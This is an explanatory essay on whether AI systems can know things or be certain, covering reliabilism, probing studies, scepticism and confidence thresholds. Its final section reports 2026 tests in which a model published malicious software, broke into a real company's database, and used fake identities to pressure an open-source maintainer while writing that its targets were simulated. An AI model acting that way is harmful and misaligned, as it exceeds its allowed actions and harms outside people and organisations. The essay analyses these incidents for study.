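Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom were philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models did not know anything and 11% said that they did. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that models did not know anything and 34% said that they did. The others were undecided or thought the question unclear. In both groups, more people thought that models could know things in theory than thought that they already did, at 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists.

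Part of the disagreement may have been about the definition. Among computer scientists, 52% agreed with the true-belief definition, while 49% of philosophers disagreed with it. The virtue definition was the most popular, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists in favour. It is also one of the hardest to apply, because testing a model for intellectual virtue is still an open problem, according to Fierro and colleagues.

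The survey records the 2024 opinions of volunteers whom the researchers reached through mailing lists and personal contacts. About 38 of them were computer scientists, so the difference between 34% and 31% is roughly one person. The questionnaire also presented true belief without the requirement about consequences, which may be why some philosophers rejected it. Respondents were judging the models of the time, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would say about current ones.

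### Reliability as a test of knowledge

Reliabilism offers a test closer to what developers already do. In its best-known version, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. Good eyesight and careful reasoning are reliable in this sense, but guesswork and wishful thinking aren't. On the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, S knows p if p is true, S believes p, and a reliable process produced the belief. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it has to be well above half.

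An auditor can apply this account without asking the model for its reasons, which critics regard as a fault. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman believes, correctly, that the President is in New York, but BonJour thought this belief was not justified. A model that reliably identifies who wrote obscure novels, with no indication of where its answers come from, is in a similar position.

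Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases by comparing the process with those they already consider reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles the unreliable ones. If so, people may disagree about whether a model knows something partly because some trust language models and others don't.

To test reliability, an auditor first chooses a class of questions and then measures how often the model answers them correctly. The sample should reflect how often each question comes up in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies a formula from traditional software testing:

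P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that a user will ask question x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. A model's reliability therefore depends on who is using it. Suppose a model is right about common animals 99% of the time and about rare ones 70% of the time. A teacher who asks about common animals in 90% of questions will get correct answers 96.1% of the time, while a zoologist who asks about them in only 20% will get correct answers 75.8% of the time.

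Benchmarks of hard questions don't measure this kind of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, even many errors on exotic questions may have little bearing on a model's reliability in ordinary use.

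Sample size matters too. If a model answers 299 randomly drawn questions without a mistake, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would answer all 299 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so 300 near-copies of one question would provide much less evidence.

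Someone other than the model under test also has to grade the answers. The encyclopedia describes a driver, Roxanne, who never checks her fuel gauge against anything else. Each time she looks at it, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and so that the gauge was right. After many readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, but her method could never have shown that it wasn't. An auditor who lets a model grade its own answers risks the same mistake.

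Next, the auditor varies features that should not matter, such as wording and formatting. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete a longer sentence with the same meaning with "Hamburg". *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that even a reliable model can fail to provide knowledge, and compares such failures to Gettier cases and to beliefs that rest only on statistics. For example, someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets is almost certainly right that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. The paper turns to safety as a further condition. If a trivial rewording would have led the model to a false answer, its correct answer was at least partly luck.

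A model can also have a good record even though its answers don't respond to changes in the world. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) distinguishes reliability, which is statistical, from answerability, which is about how a representation would relate to its target if things were different. A model without access to search may name a country's president correctly only because nobody has replaced her since its training. Its accuracy on such questions will probably fall over time, so test results should be reported with the date of the test.

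### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty called the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) illustrates it with a woman who sees a maple tree through her window and believes there is a maple nearby. The process that produced her belief can be described as vision, as judging trees by the shape of their leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass. Vision in general is fairly reliable, but people are usually bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions. Reliabilism can't be used to assess her belief until someone specifies which process counts.

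The invented figures below show the same problem for a model that correctly says platypuses are mammals. Each of the first three classes contains the next. The auditor calls a process reliable if at least 90% of its answers are right.

| Class of questions | Correct answers | Share correct | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about general knowledge | 1,840 of 2,000 | 92% | Yes |
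| Whether a given animal is a mammal | 376 of 400 | 94% | Yes |
| Whether an animal that is unusual for its group is a mammal | 37 of 50 | 74% | No |
| Whether platypuses are mammals, in 20 wordings | 20 of 20 | 100% | Yes |

An auditor could change whether the model counts as "knowing" this fact by choosing a different row. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer to one question is either always right or always wrong, so this class measures little more than whether the answer is true.

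Conee and Feldman look for the right class in common sense, science and the context of the conversation, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Erik Olsson, one of several defenders of reliabilism who have replied, thinks that ordinary people tend to agree on how to describe a process. They would say that the woman formed her belief by seeing the tree, not by seeing it on a sunny afternoon. This reply is less helpful for language models, since people have no settled way of describing how a model reaches an answer.

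Jack Lyons proposes identifying the process by the algorithms that caused the belief, along with any conditions that affect how they work. This seems the most promising approach for models, because researchers can look for evidence of these algorithms. If a model decides whether an animal is a mammal by checking for fur and milk, its record on other animals is relevant, but if it has memorised a sentence about platypuses, its record on recalling similar sentences is more relevant. However, Conee and Feldman doubt that psychology will always identify a single process, and interpretability research may not do so either.

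Goldman also points out that people can judge a process reliable without being able to specify it. A man who watches his friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that she has a fairly reliable technique, even if he can't describe it. Auditors often can't specify the process they are judging either, but they can still choose the class before they see the results, explain the choice, and also report neighbouring classes. If the verdict changes from one reasonable class to another, as in the table, reporting only that the model knows would be misleading.

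### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

These tests rely on what a model says, but its activations may contain information that its answers don't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by defining knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question, they list plausible answers, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and give each answer a score:

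K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages K over every way of wording the question, and a model has perfect knowledge of a fact if the average is 1. The value depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates an answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. Internal scores can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better, on average, than any external one.

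The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

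One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave a probability of 0.761 to "BMW" and 0.012 to "Volvo", and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of generating them put 3 of 8 pairs in the right order, while the probe ordered all 8 correctly.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, although the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which required that none of the attempts contain a correct answer in any wording and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

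These results are good evidence that the activations contain information the models fail to express, but it is less clear that the models know the answers. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being correct and "Volvo" only 0.080, so a model can have "perfect knowledge" by this definition even if the probe gives every correct answer a probability below 0.5. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition would also require the models to use the information when they answer, which they don't seem to do.

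When asked whether each answer was correct, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but people in that state can often recognise the word when they hear it. It would be safer to report that a probe could identify the right answer from the model's activations.

The study has other limits. It used one wording per question, did not check whether the models knew related facts, and did not include large models. A user also could not easily exploit the hidden information. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but someone would have to know the answer to add it.

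### What a machine-checked proof shows

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If an AI system finds a proof and the checker accepts it, the theorem is proved. The theorem is then epistemically certain for anyone who has the checker's verdict and understands the formal statement, but this doesn't settle whether the AI system knows the theorem.

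Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs of a conjecture and a proof checker accepts one. On a reliabilist account, the model didn't know the theorem when it wrote that proof, because only one of its 1,000 attempts succeeded and it may have had no way to tell which one before the checker ran. But a product that combines the model with the checker, and outputs only theorems whose proofs pass, is extremely reliable. If the product can have beliefs at all, it is a much better candidate than the model alone for knowing the theorem.

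The running instance could also come to know the theorem once the software adds the checker's verdict to its input. Another instance of the same model without access to the proof might still say that the problem is open.

The belief also has to be based on the proof. The encyclopedia gives the example of Arthur, who believes two things that together imply p but believes p only because he wants it to be true. His belief in p isn't justified, even though he could have derived p from the other two beliefs. Likewise, if a model asserts a theorem because the user seems to hope it is true and finds a proof an hour later, the proof doesn't show that the model knew the theorem when it first asserted it.

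A model might also know a theorem without help from a proof checker, as a mathematician can by following a proof. To test this, auditors could ask it to prove 100 comparable theorems, with one attempt at each, and count how many proofs the checker accepts. They could also insert false steps into correct proofs and see whether the model finds them. If the checker accepted 97 of the proofs and the model found nearly all the false steps, the auditors would have a good case for saying that it knew the theorems it had proved.

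### Knowing a fact and understanding the word "know"

A language model can know facts and still make mistakes with the words "know" and "believe", just as a small child can know where the biscuits are without being able to explain the difference between knowing and believing. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) were right about 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones, but they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false than if it was true.

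In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou describes a user who says he believes that humans use only 10% of their brains. If he then asks what fraction he believes they use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%". The model has the relevant fact, but it answers a question about brains when the user asked about his belief. The newer models had much less trouble with other people's beliefs, and their accuracy fell by only 1.6% for sentences such as "Mary believes that…". Their mistakes about users therefore probably don't come from a general failure to understand "believes".

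*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested how wording affects the accuracy of 10 open models. The prompts took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. Other prompts replaced "believe" with one of 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", while with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims.

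The models often checked whether a claim was true when they should have reported what the user had said. They answered correctly for 25.1% of false claims when their chains of thought did this, and for 75.8% when they did not. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore do the task much better than they first did, although the researchers did not test closed models or longer conversations.

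"Know" differs from "believe" because it implies that the claim is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same questions, found that the 15 models tested had a poor grasp of this. A model with this weakness might agree that someone "knows" the Earth is flat. It might also use the word too freely about itself, so if the planning agent writes "I know that Mill Bridge is closed", the auditor should test it the same way as if it had written only "Mill Bridge is closed".

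## Setting how demanding the standard should be

Suppose the auditors measure the planning agent's confidence that Mill Bridge is closed, and every method they try gives 0.97. Whether they can call the agent certain depends on how much confidence certainty requires. On the strictest view, it requires a confidence of 1, so 0.97 is too low.

### Unger's argument that almost nothing is certain

In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Unger argued that people are certain of hardly anything, and therefore know hardly anything. His argument starts from words such as "flat". A flat surface has no bumps or curves at all, so nothing could be flatter. Unger called such words absolute terms because they mean that something which comes in degrees is completely absent. "Bumpy" is a relative term, since a surface can be bumpy even if others are bumpier.

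Stoutenburg, in *Unger’s Argument from Absolute Terms*, explains how Unger told the two kinds apart. "This road is very flat" means much the same as "this road is very nearly flat". "This road is very bumpy" doesn't mean that the road is very nearly bumpy, because a nearly bumpy road isn't bumpy. "Certain" behaves like "flat". Someone who is more certain of one thing than of another is either certain of the first and not of the second, or closer to being certain of the first. The argument then has four steps:

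1. "Certain" is an absolute term. A person is certain of something only if she has no doubt about it at all, so nobody could be more certain of anything else.
2. People almost never meet this condition. Those who say they are certain that cars exist would have to be so certain of it that nobody could be more certain even of his own existence.
3. A person knows something only if she is certain of it. Unger's evidence is that "He really knows it is raining, but he isn't certain of it" sounds inconsistent.
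4. So people know hardly anything, if they know anything at all.

Most sceptics argue that people's evidence isn't good enough for knowledge. Unger argues instead that people lack the psychological certainty that knowledge requires, so his argument would apply even to someone with almost perfect evidence.

Someone could use the first two steps to argue that a language model is never certain, because the function that produces its probabilities never gives any token exactly 1, apart from rounding. Unger's conclusion covers every human being, so anyone who denies on these grounds that a model was certain must also deny that its engineers were certain of anything in their report. The strict standard is also of little use to an auditor, because neither a model that gives the same answer in every run nor one that changes its answer in every other run would count as certain.

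Shane Andre objected that people ordinarily call tables flat and say they are certain that the sun will rise. Stoutenburg replies that people often say useful things that aren't true. For example, a teacher may call a wobbly figure on the board a square, though it isn't one. Unger likewise thought that people are often close enough to knowing for practical purposes. Stoutenburg accepts much of this, but asks what practical purpose could bear on knowing that there is a freckle on one's shoulder.

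The third step has less support than the first. A sentence can sound wrong without being inconsistent. "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is" is an example. Stoutenburg notes this weakness but thinks critics must explain the oddity at least as well as Unger does. Unger had abandoned the view by 1984. He had separately argued that absolute certainty is never an acceptable attitude, and *Unger's argument for skepticism revisited* (2008) rejects both premises of this argument.

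### Standards that shift with the conversation

One can answer Unger by accepting that "certain" is an absolute term but denying that its standard is the same on every occasion. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared a conversation to a baseball game. Both have a score that determines which moves are correct. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, but in a conversation the score tends to change so that what people say becomes acceptable.

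The standard of precision is part of this score. "France is hexagonal" is true enough in casual talk, but not after someone has objected that Italy isn't really shaped like a boot. If someone points out that a desk is flatter than the pavement, the standard rises and the pavement no longer counts as flat. Lewis replies to Unger that someone who called the pavement flat before the standard rose wasn't wrong, and that "certain" works the same way. He also noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall. One sceptical question at a meeting can therefore make a team reluctant to call a model certain, even though its test results haven't changed.

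Relevant alternatives theories explain more precisely what changes. In an example from Fred Dretske, a father at the zoo tells his son that the animals in a pen are zebras. He can see that they aren't lions, but he couldn't tell them apart from cleverly disguised mules. On these theories, he knows they are zebras if he can rule out the relevant alternatives, and disguised mules aren't a relevant alternative at an ordinary zoo.

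Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, built this idea into a definition. S knows that P if and only if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. "We" are the people attributing the knowledge, and S may be someone else. The evidence eliminates a possibility if S would have had different evidence if that possibility were the case. In Franck Lihoreau's list of the rules, the things that speakers can't properly ignore include whatever is actually the case, whatever S believes or ought to believe, and any possibility the speakers are paying attention to.

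For the planning agent, the evidence is mainly what is in its input, and the auditors are the ones ignoring possibilities. If someone forged the traffic report and the bridge is open, the auditors can't properly ignore the forgery, even if it never occurred to them. If the report is genuine but a colleague mentions forgery, they can no longer ignore that possibility. Under this rule, a critic could defeat any attribution just by mentioning a remote possibility, without offering evidence for it. Before testing, auditors can limit the problem by listing the alternatives they consider relevant. For Mill Bridge, these might include an outdated report, a second bridge with the same name, and the closure of a single lane.

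In *New Work for Certainty*, Beddor applies this approach to certainty. He agrees with Unger that "certain" always means the highest degree, which is why "It's certain to rain, but it could be more certain" sounds wrong. But what counts as the highest degree depends on the context. A microscopic dent may prevent a satellite antenna from counting as straight, but it wouldn't matter to someone repairing an old television. Similarly, Beddor thinks he can truly say in an ordinary conversation that it is certain that Marseille is in France, because an elaborate geographical hoax, though imaginable, isn't a relevant alternative there.

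His account also has a mathematical form, in which a proposition's certainty in a context is its probability given that no irrelevant alternative is true. Suppose the agent's evidence gives a 0.97 probability that the bridge is closed, 0.02 that it is open and the report is out of date, and 0.01 that it is open and the report is forged. If forgery is too far-fetched to consider, the probability of closure is 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98, so the closure is not certain. If the agent then finds a timestamp that rules out an outdated report, the probability becomes 0.97 / 0.97 = 1. The dispatcher can now correctly call the closure certain, but a detective investigating forged traffic reports can't, because forgery is a relevant alternative for her and the probability is therefore 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

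Stoutenburg objects to earlier versions of this reply, including Lewis's, on the grounds that a limit that moves isn't really a limit. For example, if a road and a mirror differ at all in shape, at most one of them is flat. In an overview of the debate, Andrew Moon describes the remaining choice as between the view that talk of certainty is often true and depends on context, and the view that it is often false but useful. An auditor can work with either view, since under both she still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable for the purpose at hand.

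### Knowing without being certain

A different reply to Unger is that knowledge doesn't require certainty. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, tests this by comparing certainty with truth, which knowledge clearly requires. "Everything anyone knows is true" sounds trivial, but "I'm certain of everything I know" does not. It would be pointless to follow "I know that Bill came to the party" with "In fact, he did," but it isn't odd to follow it with "In fact, I'm certain that he did."

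People also attribute knowledge to those who lack confidence. Stanley sees nothing obviously false in saying that John knows Bush is a Republican but, being cautious, is only somewhat certain of it. Unger had already discussed a student who hesitates before correctly answering that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, and an examiner who judges that the student knew the answer. Unger regarded this as loose talk, but Stanley treats it as evidence of what "know" means.

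"I know that it is raining, but I'm not certain" still sounds odd. According to Stanley, this is because people should assert something only if they are certain of it, so the second half of the sentence undermines the first. "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds just as odd, although it doesn't mention knowledge. This also explains why the oddity largely disappears when the uncertain person is someone other than the speaker, as with John.

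Beddor agrees that certainty demands more than knowledge, and points out that languages as different as Italian, Malayalam and Korean also distinguish "know for certain" from plain "know". An auditor can therefore report that the agent knew the bridge was closed but wasn't certain of it. A confidence of 0.97 may be enough for knowledge if the belief is true and the agent didn't reach it by luck.

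### Whose stakes raise the bar

Contextualists think the standard for "knows" depends on the speaker's context. John Hawthorne argues that it depends on the practical situation of the person said to know, as does Jason Stanley in a 2005 book. The two views differ when the speaker and that person have different amounts to lose.

Suppose a courier delivering a birthday card and an ambulance controller arranging a patient's transport have read the same traffic report. The courier says, "I know the bridge is closed." The controller says, "The courier doesn't know that." A contextualist can accept both statements because the controller is using a stricter standard, but it is then harder to explain why the two seem to disagree. On the stakes-based view, whether the courier knows depends on the courier's own stakes. If little depends on the delivery, the courier knows and the controller is wrong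 to deny it. But the controller, who has more at stake, may not know that the bridge is closed, even with the same report.

It would be strange if a person could lose knowledge merely by having more at stake, and early experiments gave this view little support. Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine, among others, reported in 2010 that how much was at stake made no difference to whether people without philosophical training said that someone knew something. Stakes may matter more to whether someone should act on a belief than to whether the belief is knowledge.

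The stakes-based view has a further problem with AI systems. A planning agent in the courier's place has no card to deliver and loses nothing by being wrong. Taken literally, the view would set a very undemanding standard for the agent, which could "know" that the bridge is closed when the controller relying on it does not. It would be absurd to say that a pharmacist is better placed to know the right dose because the patient is the one who will suffer from a mistake.

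A defender of the view could reply that a conscientious pharmacist makes the patient's interests her own, so they are part of her practical situation. It is unclear whether an AI agent has interests in this sense, but it does have a task, and other people have interests in the outcome. It therefore seems best to count the stakes for whoever bears the loss. For a chatbot this is usually the user, but an agent that acts by itself can also harm other people. In the 2026 security incidents, agents attacked the systems of outside organisations that had never asked them for anything.

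The same answer can also matter more to one user than to another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. The two cases therefore call for different levels of confidence.

### Turning stakes into a number

An earlier version of that paper shows how to express stakes as a threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is greater than t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence p is its true chance of being right, its expected score for answering is:

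p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering is better than silence only above the threshold. The table shows the result for a confidence of 0.97.

| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −2.00 |

The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.

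The formula also works in reverse. If a mistake is L times as bad as a correct answer is good, the threshold t is L/(1 + L). For the courier, a mistaken detour might be 9 times as bad as a correct warning is useful, which gives a threshold of 0.9. For the ambulance controller it might be 99 times as bad, which gives 0.99. An agent with a confidence of 0.97 should therefore tell the courier that the bridge is closed but tell the controller that it doesn't know. As t approaches 1, L grows without limit. This would apply Unger's standard to answering questions, and a system that could never be completely free of doubt would have to stay silent.

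The calculation is only as accurate as the value of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the rule, warns that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of success. Suppose a model is right only 88% of the time when its confidence is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.9, its confidence implies an average score of 0.70 per answer, but its actual average will be (0.88 − 0.9)/0.1 = −0.20.

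Someone also has to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a threshold in the instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that everyone knows the rule. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a hospital buying a system knows what it will use the system for and could estimate the harm a mistake would do.

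Without such instructions, a model may follow a threshold that nobody chose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that GPT-4o, now an old model, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula, it behaved as if a mistake were about 3.3 times as bad as a correct answer was good. It shifted gradually from abstaining to answering over about 10 percentage points on either side of that threshold, which corresponds to ratios from about 2 to nearly 7.

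A model won't necessarily follow the threshold it is given. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training one model to follow whatever threshold a user sets is difficult, and an earlier attempt failed. An auditor should therefore collect the answers a model gives at a stated threshold of 0.99 and check how many are right. About 300 independent answers with no mistakes are enough to support the figure.

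Most tests use a threshold of 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, so a guess always had a higher expected score than "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often gave no answer. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model.

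If Stanley is right, a person who states something flatly implies that she is certain of it. But a model that developers have selected for high scores on such tests may state its best guess just as flatly, so an assertion alone is poor evidence that the model's confidence was above any particular threshold.

### Why a high probability may not be knowledge

The lottery case is the standard objection to treating knowledge as true belief with confidence above some threshold. If a woman holds one of a million tickets and only one will win, the probability that hers will lose is 0.999999. Even with a threshold of 0.99, the scoring rule favours saying that her ticket will lose, with an expected score of 0.9999, but many philosophers deny that she knows this.

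She also reads last night's football score in a newspaper that misprints one score in 10,000. Most people would say that she knows the score, although the probability that it is correct is only 0.9999. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because under any threshold low enough for her to know the score, she would also know that her ticket will lose.

A threshold for belief has a related problem. If someone believed everything with a probability above 0.99, she would believe of each ticket in a large, fair lottery that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. Her beliefs couldn't all be true, although each would be very probable.

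Relevant alternatives theories can explain the difference. Some ticket will win, and nothing in her evidence distinguishes hers from the winner. Under Lewis's rule, people can't properly ignore a possibility that closely resembles one they can't properly ignore. They can't ignore the possibility that the actual winning ticket wins, so they can't ignore the possibility that hers does either. In ordinary circumstances they can ignore the possibility of a misprint. Beddor's account of certainty gives a similar result, because a proposition is certain only if it holds in every relevant alternative, and no probability below 1 is enough.

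Some philosophers instead accept that the woman knows her ticket will lose. They think people are reluctant to say so because a lottery makes them think about winning. This view keeps the threshold, but it would also mean that she could know that almost every other ticket will lose without learning anything about any of them.

The same problem can arise with the planning agent. Suppose one running instance has no traffic report and concludes that Mill Bridge is open because it has been closed on only 1 of the last 2,000 days. On a different day, another instance reads an official notice that the bridge is closed and concludes that it is. Such notices are right 99% of the time. If both conclusions are true, the first has the higher probability (0.9995 against 0.99), but the second is the better candidate for knowledge, because the first instance would have concluded that the bridge was open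 even on the day it was closed.

An auditor who wants to write that an AI system "knew" something should set a threshold for confidence and check that the system's answer depends on evidence about the particular case. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer may need only the threshold. For example, it is sensible to bet that a lottery ticket will lose, whether or not anyone knows that it will.

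### One standard or two

People disagree about whether AI systems should meet the same standard as people before anyone calls them certain or says that they know something. The simplest argument for a single standard is that the words are the same, so a reader who sees "the model knew that the website was real" will assume that "knew" means what it means about a person. The reader will misunderstand a writer who uses a special definition without explaining it. A separate standard can also be unfair in ways that are easy to miss. For example, someone who cites a model's remaining 3% of doubt as proof that it knows nothing would rarely apply that test to a doctor.

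There is also a precedent for using one rule for both people and AI systems. Kalai and colleagues note that some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers, with the penalty made clear in the instructions. A student who knows the penalty can decide when to guess, and the threshold formula applies to her just as it does to a model.

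Scale alone doesn't justify a stricter standard for AI systems, though those who favour one can point to it. A system that answers ten million questions a day and is right 97% of the time makes 300,000 mistakes a day, far more than any doctor. But the benefits grow along with the harm. If a mistake does each user 9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the right threshold is 0.9 whether there are ten users or ten million. Scale does matter when mistakes are connected. If the agent wrongly sends one driver away from Mill Bridge, that driver loses a few minutes, but if it sends every driver in the city to the same narrow detour, an ambulance may get stuck behind them, and each mistake does much more harm.

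A second argument for a stricter standard is that a confident manner is a worse guide to a model's state than to a person's, since it may be a product of training. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before concluding that a model is certain, but not to change what certainty is. Similarly, a doctor may need an extra test to diagnose the same disease in a patient who can't describe his symptoms.

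A third argument is that a person who gives bad advice may lose her reputation or her job, while a model has nothing comparable to lose. Users may reasonably want some other protection, such as a higher threshold or a human check. But this too concerns when to rely on a system, rather than whether it knows something. A tenured professor with nothing to fear from a mistake doesn't need more evidence than a junior colleague to know the same fact.

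On balance, the case for holding people and AI systems to a single standard is stronger, provided that the standard varies with the stakes, as it already does for people. People expect more of a pilot reading a fuel gauge than of a friend answering a quiz question, and they can likewise expect more of an AI system that does the pilot's job. "Certain" and "knows" can keep their ordinary meanings, even though the threshold will often be higher for AI systems, because developers use them where mistakes spread, and the evidence will usually need to be better.

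A single standard also makes it harder to choose whichever threshold is convenient. A developer benefits from a low threshold for "knows" when advertising a medical assistant, but from a high one after an incident, because it can then deny that its agent knew the target was real. Auditors who want to show that an agent was at fault are tempted to set a low threshold. Developers and auditors should both fix the threshold and list the relevant alternatives before they see which verdict the evidence supports.

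## How a developer and its auditors described the same model's belief

Two security incidents involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 became public in the summer of 2026. In a test conducted for Anthropic, the model published malicious software on a public registry and got into a real company's database. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. In both tests, it often wrote that its targets were simulated. Anthropic and AISI then had to decide whether to say that it believed this.

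In Anthropic's test, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also points out. A model that has been told it is offline has some reason to think a website is an imitation, while a model with open access has much less. A finding about what Mythos 5 believed in one incident may therefore not be true of the other.

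### Anthropic's account in July

Anthropic published its first account on July 30, a week after it began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It wrote that Claude had believed everything it first encountered was part of the simulation, and that this was arguably reasonable. Security tests often contain realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. Mythos 5's chain of thought also seemed to show how it had reached the belief. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet were real. The websites' security certificates and the date on the systems, in 2026, were genuine, but the model then rejected this possibility because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the certificates and thought the date must be staged.

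Anthropic made one criticism that didn't depend on this belief, writing that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed about its environment". But the belief was central to Anthropic's overall verdict that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that Anthropic gave Congress a similar explanation, blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked it back.

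On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew the strong claim about belief, because it had rested solely on what Claude said. Anthropic explained that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That excuses the limited evidence but not the strong claim, because Anthropic could have written "Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation" just as quickly and would not have had to withdraw it.

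### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It took the outputs the model had received from programs and websites during the incident, showed each one by itself to separate instances of Mythos 5, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's chain of thought had clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

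The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the separate instances were answering a direct question. But even among the outputs it took a position on, the original instance called fewer than 2% real.

A better defence of the model is that it had read the prompt, unlike the separate instances. Suppose the prompt justified a credence of only 0.01 that the internet was real, and each output was four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After one such output the credence should be about 0.04, so the model could reasonably go on assuming a simulation. After five independent outputs it should be about 0.91. The outputs weren't independent, because a good enough simulation would produce all of them, so the credence should still have risen, but more slowly than this.

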